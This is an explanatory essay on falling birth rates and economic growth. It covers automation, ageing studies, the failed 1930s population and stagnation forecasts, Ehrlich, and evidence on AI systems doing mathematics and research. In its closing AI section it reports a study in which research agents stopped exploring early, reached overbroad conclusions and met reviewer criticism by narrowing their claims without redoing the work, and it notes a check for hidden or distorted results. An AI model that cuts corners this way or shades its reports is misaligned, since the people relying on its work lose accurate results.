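### Why scarcity might raise output

Acemoglu and colleagues explain their results by automation. When young workers are scarce, machines that replace them become more profitable, so firms develop and install more of them. In their model, with the number of older workers and the stock of ordinary capital held fixed,

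percentage change in output = s × (1 − a/b) × percentage change in young workers

Here s is young workers' share of output, a measures how much the value of an extra young worker falls as automation increases, and b measures how quickly the gains from further automation diminish. If technology does not respond, a is zero, and a 10 percent fall in the number of young workers cuts output by 6 percent when s is 60 percent. If a equals b, automation makes up the whole loss, and if a is larger than b, output rises.

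In the model, firms had not already installed such profitable machines because the company that develops the technology captures only part of its benefit, so it develops too little. A shortage of workers pushes development closer to the best level. Without some inefficiency of this kind, losing workers could not leave the economy better off after paying for the machines.

The size of the response is at least plausible. Fifty years after the birth rate drops by a point, the working-age population is about 16 log points smaller than it would have been, which should reduce output by nearly 10 log points. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that TFP is about 15 log points higher by then, more than enough to offset that loss. But TFP can rise for many reasons, so the estimate does not show that automation is the cause.

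More direct evidence for the role of technology is mixed. Countries with lower birth rates shifted their exports towards high-tech goods, and a larger share of their patents covered information technology. The share of patents for automation also rose, but that estimate is statistically significant only in the first decade. The economists found little support for three rival explanations: more women in paid work, more schooling, and a faster move out of farming. They acknowledge that their evidence on technology is still indirect.

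### Soldiers and civilians

A fall in births makes a population both smaller and older. Acemoglu and colleagues used deaths in the Second World War to separate the two effects, because military deaths were concentrated among young men while civilian deaths were spread more evenly across ages.

Across 31 countries, losing 1 percent of the 1935 population through military deaths was associated with 9.1 log points higher GDP per person in 1985. The same loss through civilian deaths was associated with 3.6 log points lower GDP per person, but this result was not statistically significant. In the 18 countries with data on age, GDP per person was 4.5 log points higher with military deaths and 4.6 log points lower with civilian deaths, and only the result for civilian deaths was significant. The economists conclude that a scarcity of young workers, rather than a smaller population, raises productivity.

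This is weak evidence, because the comparison controls only for income in 1935. Germany, for example, lost many soldiers, but it was also a leading industrial country that grew quickly as it rebuilt. If the civilian result is right, it suggests that losing people without changing the age mix makes a country poorer, so population decline may not be harmless.

### Evidence that ageing slows growth

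In *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth, the Labor Force, and Productivity* (2023), Maestas, Mullen and Powell compared American states from 1980 to 2010. Young people tend to leave declining states, which can make weak growth look like a result of ageing. To avoid this problem, the economists used national survival rates and each state's age structure ten years earlier to predict how fast the state would age. They based their comparison only on this predicted ageing.

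They found that a 10 percent increase in the share of adults aged 60 or over, equal to about 2.4 percentage points, reduced GDP per adult by 5.5 percent. About a third of the loss came from fewer people working and two thirds from lower output per hour. Ageing slowed American growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year over the period, and they projected a loss of 0.6 points a year for the 2020s. The estimates were similar when they used age structures from 20, 30 or 40 years earlier, though the 40-year estimate was not statistically significant.

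Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result and then varied the method. Without controls for each state's mix of industries, the 5.5 percent loss shrank to 0.3 percent. With those controls but without Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia, it was 3.5 percent and no longer statistically significant. Controlling for industry makes sense, though, because a state that depended on a declining industry would have grown slowly anyway. Similar controls also reduce Acemoglu and colleagues' own estimate for commuting zones, from 11 log points to 7, or to 3 with all the other controls. Both results depend on choices that economists can reasonably disagree about.

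Acemoglu and colleagues also dispute work by the economist Fumio Hayashi, who studied 52 countries that had already completed the shift to long lives and small families. Among these countries, annual growth between 1990 and 2020 was about a third of a percentage point slower where the ratio of older to younger adults was 10 percent higher. The effect disappeared when Acemoglu and colleagues used the change in the ratio instead of its level. Smith takes Hayashi's work to suggest that falling births help countries with high fertility and hurt those already below replacement. But Acemoglu and colleagues find that lower births go with faster growth in Hayashi's group of countries too, by a similar 21 log points (standard error 10).

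Slower growth in the labour force may also mean fewer new companies. If existing firms shrink by 1 percent a year and the labour force grows by 2 percent, new firms have to employ the remaining 3 percent. If labour force growth drops to half a percent, new firms have to employ only 1.5 percent, half as much. In *Demographic Origins of the Start-up Deficit* (2024), Karahan, Pugsley and Şahin attribute roughly two thirds of the long decline in the American start-up rate to slower labour force growth, and test this explanation by comparing states whose labour supply grew at different speeds. Fewer start-ups could slow the spread of new products and methods. But any such loss should already appear in comparisons of output between countries, so adding it separately would count it twice.

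These findings can be partly reconciled because they concern different ends of the age range. A fall in births first reduces the number of younger workers, and the number of older workers doesn't drop until about 50 years later. Maestas and colleagues measured the effect of large generations reaching 60. A shortage of 25-year-olds could encourage automation while a growing number of 65-year-olds reduces the share of people in work. Maestas and colleagues also looked at changes over ten years, which may be too short for firms to develop and adopt new technology, and they divided output by the whole adult population, including retirees.

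### Japan

The choice between measuring growth per person and per working-age adult matters most for Japan, whose working-age population has been shrinking since the 1990s. *The Wealth of Working Nations* (Fernández-Villaverde, Ventura and Yao, 2025) reports that Japanese output per working-age adult grew by 31.9 percent between 1998 and 2019, slightly more than the 29.5 percent in the United States. Growth per person was much weaker because a falling share of the population was of working age. For example, if that share falls from 70 to 60 percent, a 32 percent rise in output per working-age adult becomes a 13 percent rise per person.

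Japan therefore shows that a country can lose workers for two decades without its remaining workers falling further behind. The measure somewhat overstates Japan's performance, though, because it includes the output of people past the usual retirement age but leaves those people out of the denominator. Smith would prefer output per hour, which has grown slowly in Japan. Good performance per worker also doesn't remove the burden on public finances. In Works in Progress' *The economics of the baby bust*, Fernández-Villaverde points out that rapid population decline affects the growth of total GDP, which matters for pensions and public debt.

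### What comparing countries cannot show

Japan could keep growing partly because it could use ideas from everywhere else. The main limit of all this evidence is that comparing countries can't reveal a slowdown they share because the world's supply of ideas has dwindled. Suppose a country with few births grows by 2.5 percent a year and one with many births by 2 percent. If both lose a percentage point, they grow by 1.5 and 1 percent, and the gap between them is still half a point.

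Acemoglu and colleagues' method is designed to remove whatever is common to all countries in a given period, so it can't detect effects that all countries share. Their claim that the results are inconsistent with models in which larger populations drive growth therefore goes too far. In Jones's theory ideas cross borders, so a country's own birth rate need not have much effect on the ideas available to it. A country short of workers can also buy robots invented abroad, which raises its TFP without adding to the world's knowledge.

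Most of the declines in births they studied also started from high levels. South Korea's birth rate is now 0.46 per 100 people, so it could not fall by another percentage point. Fernández-Villaverde, quoted in Smith, calculates that a fertility rate of 1.56 leaves about 40 percent of the population after a century, while a rate of 0.75 leaves 3.5 percent. Only the first case resembles any of the past data. In Straus's *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*, Scott, one of Acemoglu's co-authors, says he expects China to respond with new technology, but his "hunch" is that such a large fall in population will affect its economy.

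The productivity benefit of scarcer young workers may also be temporary. The wartime comparison links higher productivity to young workers becoming scarcer relative to older ones. If fertility settles at a low level, the age mix eventually stabilises and that change stops, even though the population keeps shrinking.

### Automation as a response to scarcity

If a shortage of workers encourages automation, AI may partly be a response to population decline. Employers who can't find workers will pay more for machines, which would make it less surprising that AI arrived just as workforces began to shrink, a coincidence Andreessen considers miraculous. Demographics can hardly be the main cause of the current boom, since the leading American developers are in a country whose population is still growing. But shrinking workforces elsewhere would increase demand for AI, including after a temporary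 delay.

The same evidence weakens the case that civilization needs frontier AI to cope with a shortage of workers. Any help that countries with few births got from labour-saving technology between 1970 and 2020 came from industrial machinery, computers and ordinary software. More technology of this kind could make up for much of the shortage in the coming decades.

However, Smith notes that Acemoglu has elsewhere predicted that AI will add less than 0.53 percent to total factor productivity over ten years, and has argued that automation can push down wages without raising productivity much. If that is true of AI, it will not make up for missing workers as earlier machines may have done.

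The evidence also concerns young workers in general, many of whom do manual work that machines can take over, so we can learn little from it about scientists. In Acemoglu and colleagues' theory, a shortage of workers encourages technology that replaces them but discourages technology that makes them more productive. Fewer researchers would therefore mean less reason to build better tools for them and more reason to build machines that could do their work, if such machines are possible.

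## How did the population and stagnation forecasts of the 1930s turn out?

In the 1930s, many experts in Europe and North America expected populations there to shrink, and some economists expected lasting unemployment as a result. Instead, births rose from the early 1940s, and the next thirty years brought high employment and unusually fast economic growth. The episode is a good reason to distrust confident long-range forecasts, but weaker evidence that low birth rates correct themselves.

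### How a birth rate became a forecast

By the 1920s, more than half of Europeans lived in countries where fertility was below replacement, according to *Subreplacement fertility before the baby boom* (2008). Most of these populations were still growing because of momentum. Robert Kuczynski, a German-Jewish statistician whose flight to Britain in 1933 Schult (2020) describes in *Numbers and Norms*, popularised a measure that removes this effect. The net reproduction rate is the number of daughters an average newborn girl would have if current birth and death rates held throughout her life:

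R = sum over all ages a of f(a) × p(a)

Here f(a) is the average number of daughters a woman of age a has in a year, and p(a) is a newborn girl's chance of living to that age. If 100 girls have 75 daughters between them, R is 0.75 and each generation is three quarters the size of the last. R was close to 0.75 in England and Wales in 1933.

In *The Balance of Births and Deaths* (1928), Kuczynski calculated a net reproduction rate of 0.93 for western and northern Europe. At that rate, with 30-year generations, a population takes almost 290 years to halve, but many readers took any rate below 1 as a forecast of extinction. Like the total fertility rate, the net reproduction rate also dips when couples only postpone having children, as many did during the Depression.

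The most frightening projections assumed that birth rates would keep falling. Enid Charles, a British statistician, published *The Twilight of Parenthood* in 1934, and her publisher reissued it as *The Menace of Under-population* (1936). In one of her projections, the population of England and Wales reached 43 million in 1975 and fell to 33.6 million by 2035. In another, it fell to about 19 million. The Population Investigation Committee, a private group of experts, extended recent trends in births and deaths and arrived at far lower numbers, which the Waikato Times' *Declining Population* (1937) printed. The table compares these numbers with the actual population, in millions. The first actual figure comes from Vision of Britain's *Statistical Notes*, and the others are rounded official estimates.

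| Year | Committee's projection | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 40.7 | 40.7 (1939, without men already in the forces) |
| 1960 | 37.4 | 46 |
| 1980 | 28.8 | 50 |
| 2000 | 17.7 | 52 |
| 2020 | 8.4 | 60 |
| 2035 | 4.4 | – |

The projection was nearly right for 1940 and about seven times too low for 2020. Short-range success had made forecasters overconfident. An official forecast made after the 1921 census missed the 1931 figure by only 0.13 percent, and *Lower Birth-Rates*, a newspaper article in Papers Past, concluded that population "can be almost accurately predicted". But most of the people alive in 1931 were already alive in 1921, so the forecast's accuracy was a weak test of the ability to predict births.

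In Sweden, the economist Gunnar Myrdal and the social reformer Alva Myrdal used depopulation as an argument for the welfare state. In their 1934 book *Kris i befolkningsfrågan* ("Crisis in the Population Question"), they argued that children had become a financial burden on their parents and that society should share the cost through better housing, free health care and school meals. Swedish fertility rose from about 1.7 children per woman in the mid-1930s to about 2.6 in 1945. The reforms may have helped, but fertility also rose steeply in the United States, which did much less for parents.

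### Keynes on idle savings

John Maynard Keynes, then the most influential economist in Britain, told the Eugenics Society in *Some economic consequences of a declining population* (1937) that Britain would very soon have a stationary or shrinking population. His concern was investment. He reasoned that the demand for capital depends on the number of consumers, how much each consumes, and the average period of production, which is roughly the time between doing work and consuming the result. A house, unlike a haircut, ties up capital for decades.

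He estimated that between 1860 and 1913 Britain's population grew by 50 percent, its standard of living by about 60 percent and its period of production by at most 10 percent. Multiplying these (1.5 × 1.6 × 1.1) gives a 2.6-fold rise in the demand for capital. With a constant population, demand would have risen 1.8-fold.

Keynes then compared the demand for capital with the supply of savings. At full employment, he thought, Britain would save between 8 and 15 percent of its income. The capital stock was worth about four years' income, so investing all those savings would enlarge it by 2 to 4 percent a year. But living standards had rarely risen by more than 1 percent a year, so with a constant population businesses would want only about 1 percent more capital each year. Even at the lowest rate of saving, half the savings would go uninvested. When people save income that nobody invests, total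 spending falls and firms lay off workers.

As remedies, he proposed a more equal distribution of income, which would reduce saving because poorer people spend more of what they earn, and lower interest rates, which would make long-lived investments worthwhile. He believed that if Britain adopted them, a stationary or slowly declining population could enjoy a higher standard of living. The Spectator's *Population and Prosperity* (1937) remarked on his "positive optimism".

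### Hansen and secular stagnation

Alvin Hansen, an economist at Harvard, gave the American version of the argument in his presidential address to the American Economic Association in December 1938. The US economy had contracted by more than a quarter between 1929 and 1933, recovered strongly, and then fallen back into recession (Andolfatto 2016, *Alvin Hansen's secular stagnation*). Hansen wanted to explain why the recovery had ended before everyone had work. He called this condition secular stagnation, using "secular" to mean lasting rather than cyclical.

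Hansen (1939), in *Economic Progress and Declining Population Growth*, listed three sources of investment: inventions, new territory and a growing population. He estimated that population growth had accounted for about 40 percent of investment in western Europe in the late 19th century and about 60 percent in the United States, where new families needed houses and new towns needed water and power. The frontier had closed and population growth was slowing. That left invention, but no new industry had appeared in the 1930s on the scale of the railways or the car. He thought steady high output from old industries was not enough, because investment depends on growth.

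Hansen therefore opposed people who blamed machines for unemployment and who wanted "a moratorium on invention and technical progress". He argued that technology had to advance faster than before to create enough investment. He also accepted public spending, up to a point. Full employment required a national income of about $80 billion, but he feared that once income approached $70 billion, further government spending would mostly raise costs and prices.

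### Why this is not a shortage of ideas

Hansen's theory of stagnation and the Empty Planet result both begin with fewer births, but they describe different problems. Hansen thought that a country with a stationary population would need only half as much investment to keep raising income per person as fast as before, but that losing the other half would put people out of work. In Jones's model everyone has a job, and growth fades because fewer people are making discoveries.

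Demand for new houses and factories weakens as soon as population growth slows, because it depends on how fast the population is growing, while the supply of ideas weakens much later because it depends on how many people there are. Tax cuts or public works can make up for missing investment, but they do little to produce discoveries unless the money goes to research.

AI could help with either problem, for unrelated reasons. Building data centres absorbs savings and employs people even if AI never produces a discovery, so AI is already the kind of large new industry Hansen hoped for. AI can relieve a shortage of ideas only by doing research or making researchers more productive.

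### What happened instead

Hansen expected the American population to grow by about 5 million in the 1940s, a third of its growth in the 1920s. It actually grew by about 19 million, and by a further 28 million in the 1950s. American fertility rose from about 2.1 children per woman in the mid-1930s to about 3.7 in 1957. In England and Wales it rose from 1.7 in 1933 to 2.9 in 1964. Births postponed during the Depression and the war account for only part of the boom. More people also married, they married younger, and more of them had a third child. Demographers still disagree about how much of this to attribute to prosperity, safer childbirth or easier housework.

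Immigration accounts for little of the forecasts' early error. About 1 million immigrants entered the United States legally in the 1940s and 2.5 million in the 1950s, a small part of the country's total population increase. Immigration mattered more later. In England and Wales, net migration accounted for more than half of population growth between the 2011 and 2021 censuses.

The high unemployment of the 1930s ended before most of the baby boom. War spending cut the American unemployment rate to about 1 percent by 1944 and pushed the economy far past the level at which Hansen thought public spending would stop working, though price controls and rationing helped contain inflation. When military spending collapsed after 1945, many economists expected the slump to return, but private investment rose in its place and unemployment stayed around 4 percent. Builders started nearly 2 million homes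 in 1950, up from about 400,000 in 1938.

Hansen was also wrong about technology, apparently even as he spoke. The economic historian Alexander Field argued in *The Most Technologically Progressive Decade of the Century* (2003) that American total factor productivity grew faster between 1929 and 1941 than in any comparable period of the century, at over 2 percent a year. Later estimates are somewhat lower but don't suggest that innovation had stopped. Firms were adopting new chemicals, better engines and more efficient ways of organising factories, while mass unemployment hid the gains. Productivity growth remained fast until the early 1970s.

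Chris Gay, a columnist for The Globe and Mail, writes that events proved Hansen "spectacularly wrong" (*A shrinking population might actually be a good thing*, 2026). That is a fair judgment of Hansen's forecasts of population and technology, but a less fair one of his theory, which held that stagnation would follow if population growth and major inventions both failed. Neither did, and governments also kept spending a much larger share of national income than before the war, as his followers recommended. Keynes's argument also went untested, because the population decline he was preparing Britain for never came.

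### Did anyone foresee the reversal?

Some people rejected the projections, but few predicted anything like the baby boom. In February 1937, the Conservative MP Ronald Cartland asked the House of Commons to call for an official inquiry into population decline. He said that children under 15 would fall from 23 percent of the population to 7 percent within a few decades. In the mid-1970s they were still about 23 percent. He also cited an estimate, which he did not necessarily accept, that Britain would need only 4,500 new houses a year by 1957. It built about 300,000 that year. When Cartland conceded that the birth rate might conceivably rise again, the Labour MP George Griffiths called out, correctly but without giving reasons, "It will later on" (Hansard, 1937, the official record of Parliament).

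Ministers had been more careful two years earlier. One MP asked what the population would be in thirty years if the birth rate kept falling as it had. The rate had dropped from 28.0 per 1,000 people in 1904 to 14.8 in 1934, so an equal drop would have left 1.6 in 1964. The government replied that nobody could make a forecast that way (Hansard, 1935). The actual rate in 1964 was 18.5. The health minister, Sir Hilton Young, was also asked to confirm that England and Wales would have only 3.4 million children by 1976. He answered that the future birth rate was "entirely problematical" and that equally credible assumptions gave much higher figures (Hansard's *Child population*). England and Wales had about 11 million children in 1976.

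Young did not predict a boom either, but he saw that a projection is only as reliable as its assumptions. Experts were slow to accept this. The Royal Commission on Population, set up by the government in 1944, prepared sixteen projections on different assumptions, according to *An Estimate of the Future Population of England and Wales*. In July 1946, MPs were still debating how the state could encourage births (Hansard, 1946), although births that year would be about 40 percent higher than in 1941.

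### The return of secular stagnation

Economists used the term "secular stagnation" more and more until 1950 and then gradually dropped it, according to a search of academic journals in Backhouse and Boianovsky's *Secular stagnation*. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, revived the term in a speech at the International Monetary Fund in November 2013. He observed that the American economy had not overheated even during the housing bubble before 2008, and that the recovery since had been weak.

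Summers restated the problem in terms of interest rates, as Boianovsky (2015) explains in *A brief history of secular stagnation*. The natural rate of interest is the rate, after inflation, at which businesses want to invest as much as people want to save at full employment. If it fell to −3 percent while inflation was 2 percent, the central bank would have to set its rate at −1 percent. But the bank cannot go far below zero, because people would withdraw their money and hold cash. If it cannot set the rate low enough, people want to save more than businesses want to invest, and the economy stays depressed. Slower population growth is one of several possible causes of a fall in the natural rate. Former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke dismissed the idea, while his successor, Janet Yellen, took it seriously.

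In January 2020, the Financial Times' *The costs of a declining population* said that Keynes had worried "a couple of generations too soon" and that his warning now read like a prophecy. Within three years the problem was too much spending. American inflation reached 9.1 percent in June 2022, and the Federal Reserve raised its interest rate from near zero to above 5 percent by the summer of 2023, yet unemployment stayed below 4 percent for most of that time. Summers, who had warned in 2021 that pandemic relief could set off inflation, said in 2023 that he no longer expected a return to very low rates. The economist Olivier Blanchard disagreed, and the IMF also expected rates to fall back, partly because of ageing.

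The inflation does not settle their disagreement, because it followed broken supply chains and very large government deficits, and deficits are a standard remedy for secular stagnation. Japan, with its shrinking workforce, offers a longer test. For most of the time since the 1990s, it had near-zero interest rates and heavy government borrowing, which fits the theory. But unemployment never rose much above 5 percent, so an ageing country can apparently avoid mass unemployment by taking on a large public debt.

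### Ehrlich's famine

The baby boom helped turn fear of depopulation into fear of overpopulation, as UnHerd notes. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that the battle to feed humanity was already lost and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s whatever anyone did. He was especially pessimistic about India.

Famines in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and Cambodia killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than hundreds of millions. World food production grew faster than population. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970 as farmers planted high-yielding varieties and used more fertiliser and irrigation. India now has well over twice as many people as when Ehrlich wrote.

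Ehrlich's mistake was less excusable than the interwar demographers', because plant breeders had developed the new wheat before his book appeared and Indian farmers were already sowing it. He also wrote just as world population growth was peaking at about 2 percent a year. Fertility then fell by more than half, mostly in countries that did not force people to have fewer children. His defenders reply that warnings like his encouraged governments to invest in farming and family planning. That may be true, but he had presented the famines as unavoidable.

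### How much should these failures count?

Alarm about population has a poor record, whether the fear was decline or overpopulation. Charles's critics wanted gloomier forecasts of decline than hers, and Ehrlich's warnings of overpopulation sold millions of copies. In both cases, forecasters extended a recent trend and underestimated how much people would change their behaviour or their technology. Predicting the population of 2200 now is at least as difficult.

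These forecasts are famous because they failed, so judging by them alone exaggerates how often long forecasts go wrong. In 1958, for example, the United Nations projected that the world would have about 6.3 billion people in 2000, and the actual number was a little over 6.1 billion.

Low fertility is also more widespread today than in the 1930s, and it has lasted longer. Duncan Sandys, who seconded Cartland's motion, said that Europe, the United States and the British Dominions were failing to replace themselves, and he expected Russia, China and India to keep growing. Now fertility in India and China is below replacement too. Interwar fertility stayed below replacement for about twenty years in most of the countries concerned, and part of the drop came from postponed births. Fertility in Japan and Germany has been below replacement for about fifty years, and where women's completed family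 sizes have fallen low, they have not rebounded. Immigration can support one country's population, as it has in England and Wales, but not the world's.

The baby boom only interrupted the decline in fertility. Fertility in England and Wales fell below replacement again in 1973 and is now about 1.4 children per woman, lower than in 1933. Interwar demographers got the next forty years badly wrong, but they were right that prosperous people with access to contraception might choose to have fewer than two children. Nobody planned the boom or has managed to repeat it, and experts still can't fully explain it, so it would be risky for a government to count on another.

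The recovery in births also contributed little to the technological progress that accompanied it. A child born in 1946 could hardly have joined a research laboratory before the late 1960s, so people born before the boom made nearly all the discoveries behind postwar growth. Productivity growth slowed in the 1970s, just as the boom generation was starting work.

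## Can AI systems do research in place of people?

A baby boom would take decades to produce more researchers, but AI systems already do parts of a researcher's work. They have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and they can run computer experiments for days with little help. There is much less evidence that they can choose a good question or recognise when an answer is good enough.

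A research project involves choosing a question, forming hypotheses, designing and running experiments, analysing the results, and judging whether the answer is correct and worth having. AI can help a person with these steps, replace the person, or find things that people would not have found. Help is worth less than replacement to a shrinking population, because even if AI doubles what each researcher achieves, total research still falls as the number of researchers falls. Total research stops depending on the number of researchers only when AI can carry out whole projects without them.

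### Mathematics

AI has made the most progress in mathematics, where research needs no laboratory and computers can check many of the results. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language made for this purpose.

AI has improved very quickly at research mathematics. In October 2025, an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the model had only found solutions that people had already published. In February 2026, AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level problems in the First Proof challenge, with varying amounts of human help (Quanta Magazine, *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, 2026). By August, OpenAI had ten new results on problems on which there had been no progress for at least a decade. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical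 computer science*, the company states that its model generated the arguments, while people helped to prepare the manuscripts and the Lean proofs.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. If each group answers one problem, about 9 percent of the problems led to results that OpenAI published. The average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. A spokesperson said that nearly all the results came from one AI agent given one instruction, though some took several attempts (Toyo Keizai's *研究活動はAIに奪われるのか､それとも加速するのか*).

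Mathematicians are still checking the manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error. OpenAI also revised 14 others. About 42 percent of the main results have Lean proofs. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, worries about the rest. He expects most of the results to be right or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Some papers are so badly written that experts can't follow them. One mathematician said he would have thrown away the solution to his favourite problem if he had received it as a journal editor (Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026)).

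Lean confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a mathematician still has to check that the statement matches the original problem. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later found that the Lean proof and the written paper contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version probably does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Separately, two mathematicians who had been working on Navier–Stokes allege that OpenAI accessed their data and used their ideas, which the company denies.

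Outsiders can measure AI's ability better when they choose the problems themselves. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, to pick the most interesting and difficult ones still open. He chose 68, and a solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the results for five models, each given one attempt per problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, solved two, and the other four solved none.

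With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five problems. All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, which is less than a year's pay for a junior mathematician at many American universities. The test understates what Astra can do because it accepts only Lean proofs. An earlier AI solution to another Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

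By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many from OpenAI's October release (Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026)). This total isn't comparable with Astra's score of two, since it includes solutions by anyone at any cost. But all 68 problems had been open in August, so solutions were coming far faster than mathematicians had produced them before.

People might not have reached some of these results for a long time. On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems. If the proof holds, the model found something that most experts were not looking for. The same day, OpenAI claimed a result about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, but it has not released the 1,147-page proof, so outsiders cannot assess it.

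### Hypotheses in the laboratory

In experimental science, even a good hypothesis still has to be confirmed by experiments. José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, tested a Google system called AI co-scientist in 2025. His group had worked out how certain pieces of DNA spread between many species of bacteria, but had not yet published the finding. He gave the question to the system, and two days later its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA spreads by using the tails of different viruses, which his experiments had already confirmed.

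His group had spent about ten years on the question, but most of that time went into experiments, which the system did not do. The system also had access to a 2023 paper in which the group had described part of the mechanism. The test shows that AI can combine published clues into a hypothesis that a leading expert considers right, but not that AI could have done the project.

It can also be hard to tell how much of a claimed AI discovery came from people. In September 2026, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude helped with research that was already well advanced.

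### A whole research project

AI research is a good test of whether AI can do an entire project, since most of it happens on computers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents could not look up the answers because nobody had published them. For each question, they had six days, $3,000 for the model and additional money for computing. The papers' original authors then graded the results as conference reviewers.

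The authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents' performance varied greatly from one step to the next:

- **Hypotheses.** The authors found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches.
- **Experiments.** The agents set up and repaired their own computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But they tested their best ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, then dropped them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five.
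- **Analysis.** After a handful of methods failed, one agent concluded that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper, called this "a huge leap".
- **Judgement.** The agents had AI reviewers that repeatedly told them their drafts were not good enough. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, and finished with more than half the model budget unspent.

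The agents were at least honest. Kirgis and colleagues found no evidence that they had hidden or distorted results to get a better grade.

Before the experiment, the team asked 12 of its members for predictions. Nearly all who answered expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents did not, so even specialists had underestimated their engineering ability. For the research itself, the specialists' median estimate of a 30 percent chance of acceptance was reasonable.

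The study's two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the work, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. The researchers repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw mostly the same failures, but they have not yet tested Astra or Anthropic's newest models.

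Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. In an Anthropic experiment on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, two human researchers spent about a week and closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible results. Claude agents closed 97 percent, working a combined 800 hours and using about $18,000 of computing (Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*). People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, the agents designed every experiment.

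That contrast helps explain why progress in mathematics has been so fast. With a proof checker, an agent can test each attempt and keep trying until one succeeds. In the NeurIPS projects, the agents had to decide for themselves what counted as success.

### What the AI companies report about themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. These figures are the most extensive evidence on the subject, but the companies chose the measures, hold the data and gain from appearing to be ahead.

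OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days (*Research acceleration*, 2026). Anthropic's index rates AI involvement from 0 (none) to 5 (no human in the loop). Claude "leads" when it reaches level 4, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*).

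| Company's own measure | Result | How the company judged it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: successful 4–8 hour tasks in which a person intervened | over half | AI classifier |
| OpenAI: agents' working time per human workday | 3.1 workdays | usage records |
| Anthropic: most open-ended coding tasks that succeeded | 76% (May 2026) | Claude |
| Anthropic: speedup of code that trains a small model | 52-fold (April 2026) | timed test |
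| Anthropic's index: AI research that Claude leads | 26% (August 2026) | internal records, rated by Claude models |
| Anthropic's index: AI research with no human in the loop | none | internal records, rated by Claude models |

OpenAI's figure for interventions covers only successful tasks. If agents failed at others, they completed an even smaller share of all tasks without intervention. But an intervention could be as small as one correction. The 3.1 workdays measure how long agents ran, so they don't mean that OpenAI has the equivalent of three extra researchers for each one it employs.

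Anthropic's figure of 26 percent is up from less than 1 percent in February, a very large rise if the ratings are consistent. But the figure covers supervised work, and Anthropic says AI has not yet completely replaced people in any measured part of the company's research.

Both companies report that people still choose the direction of research. High-level planning accounts for a tiny share of what OpenAI's agents write, and OpenAI's researchers decide which ideas and results to pursue. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI hopes that by March 2028 it will have built an "automated AI researcher" that would set its own research questions.

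AI may replace junior researchers well before senior ones. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks. Companies that stop hiring interns save money at first, but senior researchers mostly develop their judgement while working as juniors. If research still needs human judgement, ending intern hiring could worsen the shortage of researchers.

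### Does AI narrow what scientists study?

More research by each scientist doesn't guarantee a wider range of discoveries. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2026), Qianyue Hao and colleagues analysed 41 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers and received nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. But AI-assisted research covered a range of topics almost 5 percent narrower, and scientists built on one another's work less. This is probably because AI works best on questions with plenty of data, which draws scientists towards established fields.

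The difference in output partly reflects who adopts AI, since ambitious and well-funded scientists may do so first. Most of the papers also predate today's agents, which can search the literature of many fields at once. In 2025, MIT disavowed a study that had seemed to provide better evidence on productivity within a single laboratory. The 2024 study had reported that AI helped a company's scientists discover 44 percent more materials.

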